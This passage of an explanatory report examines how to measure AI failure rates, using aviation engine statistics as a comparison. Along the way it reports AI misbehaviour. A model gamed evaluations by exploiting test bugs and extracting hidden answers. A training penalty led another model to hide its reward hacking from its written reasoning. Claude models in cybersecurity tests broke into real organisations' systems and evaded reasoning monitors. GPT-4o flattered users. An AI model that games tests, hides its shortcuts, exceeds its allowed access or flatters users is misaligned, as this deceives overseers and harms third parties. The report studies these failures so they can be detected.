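The other consistency metrics measure whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money. These matter less in creative work, where people may want variety, and Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out the metric for steps.

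Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that remains when conditions change. The researchers make tools time out or return errors, change the format of data, and reword instructions without changing their meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". They then divide the new accuracy by the original accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

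Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts whether it will succeed. The overall score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where success is 1 and failure is 0. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so overconfidence lowers the score sharply. For engines, condition monitoring is only a partial equivalent.

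Safety, in the narrow sense used here, depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are:

Safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

The rules for the airline tasks include checking the customer's identity and refunding the right amount. Another AI model judges whether the agent broke a rule, and that model makes errors of its own. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

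The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them. For example, an agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks would score 0.99 on safety. If it scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its average from 0.8 to about 0.85. They instead treat safety as a separate requirement, so good scores on the other dimensions can't make up for failing it.

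This is sensible, but the safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of tasks gets the same score, 0.975, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of them. Most people would prefer a few more wrong refunds to a leak of customers' data. The FAA's guidance on engine repairs avoids this problem by setting separate limits for serious and severe events, and a count of AI failures could do the same.

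These metrics describe tests better than ordinary use, where people rarely give an agent the same job five times. A provider could count rule violations from its logs, but it would have to measure consistency and robustness in the laboratory. The group found only small gains in reliability over two years of new models, but its results come from laboratory tests, so they are not failure rates in service.

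### Conversations, tasks, tokens or hours

An engine-hour is a natural unit because an engine does roughly the same work in each hour of cruise. AI systems have no such unit. A conversation may be a single question or a day of programming. Tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, are easy to count, but a model can use more of them without doing more work. The number of hours an agent spends on a task depends on how fast it is.

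Suppose an old agent takes 30 minutes and 20,000 tokens to do a job, a new one takes 10 minutes and 40,000 tokens, and both fail 5% of the time. The failure rate per task hasn't changed, but the rate per hour of agent work has tripled, from 0.1 to 0.3 failures, and the rate per million tokens has halved, from 2.5 to 1.25. A provider could choose whichever unit made the new agent look best.

Tasks are a better unit if people agree on where one ends and the next begins. METR counts a coherent piece of work as one task if it can't easily be split into independent parts. By this rule, 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Debugging a complicated program can be a single long task if each repair reveals another fault.

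A rate per task counts a one-minute job and a ten-hour job as equal exposure. Aviation had the same problem with rates per flight and solved most of it by counting hours instead. For AI, the best available substitute for hours is the time a skilled person would need for the task, because this doesn't change when a new model works faster or writes more.

### Time horizons

METR uses human working time to measure what agents can do. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate by task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

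METR (2026), in a review of the assumptions behind these estimates, sets out the curve, which is equivalent to:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The estimates below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

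| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
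| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% greatly shortens a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at that success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a slightly shorter 80% horizon, so the better choice depends on how much failure a user can tolerate.

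Stronger models have appeared since, but METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

Failures are also hard to count when a model cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did by exploiting bugs in the tests or extracting the hidden answers. Its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The definition of failure changes the result by a factor of more than 20, whereas the airlines' dispute over relights was about a few marginal events.

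Human working time is also a less exact measure than engine-hours. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is more trustworthy than the level, as it was for the shutdown rate in the 1960s. The horizon's doubling time, about 129 days by METR's current fit, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

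### The half-life model

A simple theory would turn these horizons into something very like a shutdown rate. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed it in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

Chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

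An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. The intuition is that a long task has many steps, and one bad step ruins it. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to fail much less often per hour of human work on long tasks than on short ones. Its 50% horizon gives 0.058 failures per hour, while its 80% horizon gives 0.19, more than three times as many. If the failure rate were exactly constant, the two figures would be equal, just as one shutdown rate describes an engine on short and long flights (leaving aside the extra risk of takeoff and climb).

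The half-life model predicts that every agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but the ratios in the table run from 4.3 to 10.3. Part of the gap arises because occasional failures on very easy tasks can distort METR's curve. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over two hours. The ratio fell from ten to about four, much closer to Ord's prediction of 3.1.

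GPT-5's record is a stronger objection. Its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures occurred at random, as in the half-life model, only 3% to 7% of these tasks should have had the same result in all six runs. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore seem to come from tasks it can't do, and trying again wouldn't help much.

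These differences between tasks could also explain why the hourly rate appears to fall. Agents fail quickly on tasks that are hard for them, and the long tasks they complete tend to be ones they are good at.

Tasks that take humans longer also aren't always harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, a 30-minute task should fail about 15 times as often as a two-minute task when failures are rare.

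Gus Hamilton has tried a more flexible alternative, the Weibull curve, in which the chance of failure per minute can rise or fall as the task goes on. METR found that it predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard curve, so the available data can't show which is right. The choice matters most at high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve implies a 99% success rate on tasks of up to 19 seconds. The half-life model, starting from the same 12-hour horizon, implies that rate on tasks of up to ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

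### When users bring harder work

Because long tasks fail more often, a shift in what people ask for can change the failure rate as much as a new model can. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and 10% of its tasks are long. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. A new model halves both rates, to 0.5% and 10%. Users respond by giving it more ambitious work, until half its tasks are long. The overall rate rises to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.25%.

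The agent has become twice as reliable at every kind of task, but its overall failure rate has risen by 81% because people now give it harder tasks. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. People do seem to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks, and that the agents were succeeding more often. In aviation, the change in use may have had the opposite effect, with longer flights lowering the hourly shutdown rate.

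The usual remedy is to report each category of task separately, or to calculate the overall rates using the same mix of tasks for both models. With 10% long tasks, the new model's rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.45%, half the old model's 2.9%. With 50% long tasks, the old model's rate would have been 10.5%, twice the new model's 5.25%.

The two calculations agree only because both categories improved equally. Suppose instead that the new model fails on 0.5% of short tasks but 22% of long ones. Its overall failure rate is then lower than the old model's with the old mix of tasks (2.65% against 2.9%) but higher with the new mix (11.25% against 10.5%). Whoever chooses the mix can decide whether the agent appears to have improved, so anyone who publishes a failure rate should also publish the rate for each category.

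Categories can also hide changes in the tasks they contain. For example, a "long" category might include every task over an hour. An agent that follows the half-life model with a 12-hour horizon fails 11% of two-hour tasks. If a new model doubles the horizon to 24 hours and users start giving it eight-hour tasks, the failure rate on "long" tasks rises to 21%. Narrower categories would help, but each would contain fewer tasks, and somebody would have to estimate how long each task would take a person.

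Reweighting fails when people give agents new kinds of task. If nobody gave last year's agent a week-long task, there is no old failure rate to compare with this year's. Keeping last year's mix of tasks would leave out week-long tasks, where failures may now be most frequent and damaging. A provider could run the old model on the new tasks, but only if it had kept the model and could repeat the tasks safely.

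Using a fixed set of test tasks keeps changes in how people use an AI from affecting the measurement, but the tasks go out of date. METR (2026) wrote that updating its tasks had highlighted how important it is to define which distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. Even the enlarged set of 228 tasks has only five that take a person 16 hours or more.

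## AI failures that nobody reports

A crew will almost certainly notice a stopped engine, but a user may not notice when a chatbot is wrong, because a confident wrong answer reads much like a right one. In the provider's records, the exchange then looks like an ordinary conversation. A count of AI failures that relies on people to notice and report them could therefore miss most of them. The count would still show the trend in failures correctly if it always missed the same fraction, but that fraction can change.

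### How a failure escapes the count

A user may not notice an AI's mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know the answer, so they may not recognize a wrong one. This is a silent failure, one that neither the user nor the provider notices or records when it happens. Other users notice the mistake but don't report it. A programmer who sees that the suggested code won't run may fix it by hand or try another chatbot, and the provider learns no more than if the programmer had missed the error.

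A provider can't always check conversations for failures. A contract might bar it from reading a business customer's conversations, a privacy promise might require it to delete them, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers send it nothing. This can distort the failure rate, because a provider may count conversations that it can't read. Suppose it can read 80% of a million conversations, and 0.1% of both the readable and the private ones fail. Even if it finds every failure in the conversations it can read, it counts 800, and dividing by the full million gives 0.08%. If the readable share drops to 50%, the measured rate drops to 0.05% although the AI hasn't changed. Dividing by the readable conversations alone gives the right overall rate only if the private ones fail equally often.

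The AI system itself may also fail to disclose what went wrong. An agent might skip a step and report the whole task as complete, or pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. Much of what a user knows about an agent's work comes from the agent's own account, whereas a pilot reads an engine's oil pressure from a separate sensor.

### What conversation logs show

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) tried to measure how many failures leave no trace in what users write. It used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, and had Claude Opus 4.6 label them. Claude found a failure in 62,557 conversations. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those, the failure was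 visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed.

The 79% includes people who spotted the mistake and left without comment, so it is not the share of failures that users missed. In the most common pattern, the user left abruptly without explanation and may or may not have noticed the mistake. In other common cases, the user accepted a confident wrong answer, or didn't remark on the chatbot answering a slightly different question. Most of the conversations also contained only one message from the user, so there was no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

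AI models assigned the labels, which adds some uncertainty. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals such as user frustration, and a model then classified the conversation from a summary of the tags. Two models agreed on 94% of classifications when they worked from the summaries, compared with 86% when they worked from the conversations. But both models read the same summaries, so their agreement is weak evidence that the tags were right.

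The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress, but the exact failure rate is doubtful because the main sample implies a starting rate of at least 49% for such conversations. The finding that most remaining failures were invisible is much weaker, because no user was there to react to the new answers.

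The share of failures that are visible also depends on the user's skill. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 1,000 WildChat conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025 and had an AI grade each user's skill. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of their conversations, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. The most skilled had failures in 64%, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but only 22.1% of those failures were invisible.

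Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the grading model counted questioning and refining the AI's answers as signs of skill, and doing so also makes failures visible. Even so, the mix of users would affect a failure count. Clearly visible failures occurred in about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and 3% of the least skilled users'. If a service went from an even mix of these two groups to nine-tenths least skilled users, its visible failure rate would drop from about 20% to 6%, while invisible failures would rise from 17% of conversations to 20%.

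### Why complaints can fall without any improvement

Many companies already count complaints, which depend on three things:

Complaints = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that lead to a complaint

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a year, 2% of them fail, and 5% of the affected users complain. The provider receives 1,000 complaints. The next year the chatbot has two million conversations, 3% fail, and only 2% of the affected users complain, perhaps because the errors have become harder to spot or because complaining didn't help last time. The provider receives 1,200 complaints, or 600 per million conversations, so the complaint rate has fallen by 40% even though the failure rate has risen by 50%.

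Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, use this equation to interpret support tickets about an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month from early May to mid-September 2026, or roughly 27% in total. The agent may have improved by that much, but the same decline would have occurred without any improvement if the share of affected candidates who complained had fallen from 10% to 7.3%.

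Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. Reviewers who watched recordings of the interviews found that critical failures, such as lost data or sound badly out of step with the picture, fell from a peak of 6.3% to 2.5%. The firm was also attracting more candidates who had no colleague there. Zhang and Esposito suggest that such candidates may complain more readily, which would have increased the number of tickets. But if the period ends in August instead of mid-September, tickets per interview fell by only 3.8% a month, which could easily be chance. Zhang and Esposito conclude only that complaints and reviews moved in the same direction.

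For shutdowns on ETOPS flights, the last term in the equation should be close to 1 because airlines must report every one. For piston engines, it is evidently much lower.

### Auditing a sample with an AI judge

A provider that doesn't want to rely on complaints can have people check a random sample of conversations. If 0.1% of conversations fail, a reviewer has to read 1,000 on average to find one failure. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 failures, or about 100,000 conversations. At five minutes each, reading them would take more than 8,000 hours. Five minutes may be too low, since Potts and Sudhof found that a thorough review of one conversation can require extensive research. Some reviewers are also stricter than others.

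An AI judge is much cheaper, but it misses some failures and flags some good conversations. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. Among 100,000 conversations with a true failure rate of 0.1%, it flags 80 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good conversations. Those 1,079 flags amount to 1.08% of conversations, nearly 11 times the true failure rate, and 93% of the flags are wrong. If the true rate halved, the flagged rate would fall only to 1.04%.

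The standard correction comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that the flagged rate is the sum of the failures caught and the false alarms. If r is the true failure rate:

Flagged rate = catch rate × r + false-alarm rate × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the form that appears in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

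r = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (1.079% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%. But this works only if the provider knows the judge's error rates almost exactly. The table shows what happens if the provider assumes a clearance rate of 99% and is off by 0.1 percentage points.

| True clearance rate | Conversations flagged | Corrected failure rate, assuming 99% |
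|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1.18% | 0.23% |
| 99.0% | 1.08% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.98% | −0.03% |

At 98.9% the corrected estimate more than doubles, and at 99.1% it is negative, an impossible value. A mistake about the catch rate changes the estimate far less. If the judge catches 70% of failures instead of the assumed 80%, the estimate is 0.09%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample with known correct answers. In practice, these sets can be far too small for rare failures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers tested GPT-5.4's ability to tell whether two reviews of a scientific paper raised similar points. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The second result is compatible with a true accuracy on dissimilar pairs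 of anywhere from about 91% to 99%. That range may be narrow enough for counting common events, but at a failure rate of 0.1% the uncertainty would be many times larger than the rate being measured.

People would have to check about 38,000 good conversations to measure the clearance rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. If they got these by sampling conversations at random, they would also find about 38 failures. That count alone would give the failure rate to within about a third, which is more precise than the corrected estimate.

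The provider could save work by having people read only the conversations that the judge flags. In the example, they would read 1,079 conversations, confirm 80 failures and discard 999 false alarms. If the readers are right, there are at least 80 failures. To get the total, the provider still has to know how many failures the judge missed, which is hard to estimate because there are only 20 among nearly 99,000 unflagged conversations.

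*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge monitoring a working customer-transaction agent caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. No formula can recover the true failure rate from zero flags. Even when a weak judge does flag something, correcting the flagged rate for the judge's errors becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), because the correction divides by the small difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. With a catch rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the correction multiplies any error in the flagged rate by about five.

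Checklists can also miss serious failures that nobody thought to list, as happened with a test version of the interviewing agent. Zhang and Esposito found that reviewers' overall impression had dropped from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but their scores on the nine checklist categories had barely changed.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search that text for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

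*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related wording appeared in the model's reasoning. Signs of hacking in its actual solutions became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more often and leaving about four times as many hacks unmentioned.

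"Hiding" may suggest too much, since the model may just have learned to leave out words that were penalised. In a similar run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty was responsible. This was a small run that didn't feed into any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

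Aviation has a milder version of this problem when crews reduce a suspect engine to idle instead of shutting it down, which keeps it out of the ETOPS statistics. Google could see what was happening because it also measured the solutions themselves, where the penalty on the reasoning had not removed the evidence.

### Four break-ins that took months to find

Anthropic had complete records of four much more serious failures in 2026 but didn't know about them for months. All four happened in cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

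In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing its own tests, after no alarm or complaint had revealed them. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The review, which covered 141,006 test runs, started on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic reached two of the three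 affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The fourth incident happened in January but took about seven months to find. The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The four incidents don't include a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that case separately because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

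The company also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were not and had acted recklessly, so a register that classified failures by cause would have needed correcting within two months.

These were tests of hacking ability, run without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, so they are little evidence of how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how hard failures can be to detect. If both the attacker's developer and the victim can fail to notice an attack on a real company for months, a wrong paragraph in a business report could easily go unnoticed forever.

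### Searching the logs again

The same incidents also give some reason for optimism, because a provider that keeps its agents' logs can search them again whenever it has a better detector. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other sources. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

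Logs could also make trends easier to measure for AI than for engines. A broader definition of a shutdown would have spoiled the FAA's comparison with earlier years, but an AI provider could apply a new definition of failure to its old logs and recalculate all its earlier figures.

How much this helps depends on the detector. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test, since a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test is weaker still because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case. They classed the activity as harming nobody because of the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

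Logs are more useful for checking actions than answers. A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but recognizing a wrong medical answer requires medical knowledge. More capable models help with judging answers. Potts and Sudhof think their labels are reliable partly because Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than the models whose conversations it judged. By the same reasoning, they expect that monitoring the best current models as they run will be harder.

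The measured failure rate could fall without any real improvement if newer models' failures are harder to detect. Suppose an AI's true failure rate stays at 1% for two years, and today's best detector catches 90% of the older model's failures but only 50% of the newer model's subtler ones. The measured rate would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, even though the provider used the same detector on both sets of logs. The most recent measurements would be the least trustworthy, and the provider might have to revise them upwards once it had a better detector.

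## What software updates do to a reliability record

Even a provider that noticed every failure would have trouble calculating a failure rate, because its product keeps changing. After each update, the provider has to decide whether the conversations it counted before are still evidence about the system it now runs.

### What can change under one name

Retraining an AI model changes its weights, the numbers it uses to produce every answer. A provider can also leave the weights alone and change the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), the tools, the safeguards, how much the model reasons by default, or the computers that run it. The product may keep its name through all these changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch.

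An engine repair usually changes less than a software update and takes longer to reach every engine. Pratt & Whitney redesigned the PW4000's cracking compressor blades to remove one cause of failure, and the new blades were unlikely to affect the gearbox. Airlines took about two years to install most of the PW4000 improvements, so a bad part would probably have reached only some engines before anyone noticed.

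The effects of retraining are harder to contain. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. A signal added to improve one kind of response can alter the others, because they all come from the same weights. The retrained model can also reach all users almost at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and an update that April took two days to roll out.

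### Updates that made things worse

The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause this. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the new version. After two days of monitoring the full release, it realised its mistake. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

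A larger trial might not have helped. OpenAI's trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, which flattery could raise, and the same kind of signal had probably contributed to the problem. With more users, the company would have measured approval more precisely, but it would not have learned whether the model's answers deserved that approval.

Anthropic's Claude got worse in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) traces the decline to the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often.

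The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an Anthropic notice that dates one bug affecting the Claude Sonnet 4 model from August 5 to September 4. In the worst hour, bugs affected 16% of requests to the model. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, so complaints didn't point to a single cause. None of these bugs would have appeared in a log that recorded only retraining.

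The next documented case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It later tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The third change added a line to the system prompt limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API weren't affected.

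Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Anthropic's tests and its staff's use didn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug. The new prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of tests, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

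A drop that small is easy to miss. If it took the success rate from 70% to 67%, engineers would need about 3,800 tasks for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the problems.

| Problem | What the provider had changed | In effect | Duration |
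|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Weights | April 24 to about April 29, 2025 | 5 days |
| Sonnet 4 bug | Serving systems | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | 30 days |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Default setting | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | 34 days |
| Forgetful Claude Code | Handling of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
| Lower coding quality in Claude Code | System prompt | April 16 to 20, 2026 | 4 days |

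Most of this time seems to have been spent noticing and diagnosing the problems, since a provider can reverse a change within about a day. The last change also shipped alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so there was no earlier record of Claude Code with that model for comparison.

### Whether an update resets the count

The simplest way to treat an update is to ignore it and keep adding to the old totals. Aviation often does this. The PW4000's shutdown rate combined engines that had the new blades with engines that didn't. Pooling is reasonable if the update hardly changed the failure rate, but it can hide an update that made failures much more common. Suppose an AI system has had 10 million conversations and failed in 1 of every 10,000, and an update then makes failures five times as common. After another million conversations, the pooled rate is 1.4 per 10,000, although the current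 rate is 5.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why engineers should be more careful about pooling reliability records across versions of software than across versions of a machine. An engineer can improve a machine by redesigning its weakest part, testing that part, and calculating the effect on the whole. This can go wrong even with machines, since a stronger part may shift the strain to another. The method is less dependable for software because a fix can introduce a new fault, with no obvious limit to the harm it could do. In some large programs with a long history of fixes, the next fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

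Littlewood and Strigini also point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Pooling reliability records depends on that similarity. Airliners get it from what Downer calls design stability.

The opposite approach is to start again from zero after each update. This requires no assumption about how the versions are related, but it throws away a lot of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and has seen it run for t₀ hours without failing:

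Chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. A provider that updates its system every month and always resets the count could therefore never claim a better than 50% chance that a version will run for another month without a failure. Resetting the count would also let a provider erase a bad record by releasing a new version.

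If failures are extremely rare, even a program that never changes may not run long enough for its failure rate to be measured. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is over a million years of running one copy or 114 years of running 10,000 copies.

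They also show that the trend in earlier versions doesn't solve this. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

An AI service with a million copies running at once would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. That is far less than 114 years, but still too long if the provider updates the system every few weeks and resets the count each time. Resetting the count is more practical for less demanding targets. By the rule of three, 300,000 conversations without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000.

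### Giving the old record partial credit

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the choice between pooling and resetting as "all-or-nothing". They use conservative Bayesian inference to count some of the old evidence. A Bayesian calculation starts with someone's confidence in a claim and updates it as evidence arrives. The conservative version considers every starting belief that fits what the assessor can defend, and gives the lowest resulting confidence.

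The result depends on φ (phi), the confidence that the change did no harm. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, work out how much the old record can contribute at most. Suppose the old version ran forever without a failure, and the new one has had n uses without a failure since the update. If a good version fails far less often than the target rate p, their formula is approximately:

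Confidence that the new version meets the target = φ ÷ (φ + (1 − φ) × (1 − p)ⁿ)

Just after the update, n is zero and the formula gives φ. The assessor therefore can't be more confident in the new version than in the update itself, however good the old record was.

Suppose the target is one failure in 100,000 uses, the old version has a perfect record, and the assessor is 95% confident that the update did no harm. The assessor then needs about 165,000 uses of the new version without a failure to be 99% confident that it meets the target. Without the old record, an assessor who started out 80% confident in the new version would need about 321,000, roughly twice as many.

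The formula assumes that φ stays the same however good the old version was. That is plausible if the update only adds an independent safety monitor. For example, a filter that can only block an agent from deleting files shouldn't cause any new deletions. But retraining can introduce new failures, and the Claude Code prompt shows that adding a line meant to shorten answers may do so too.

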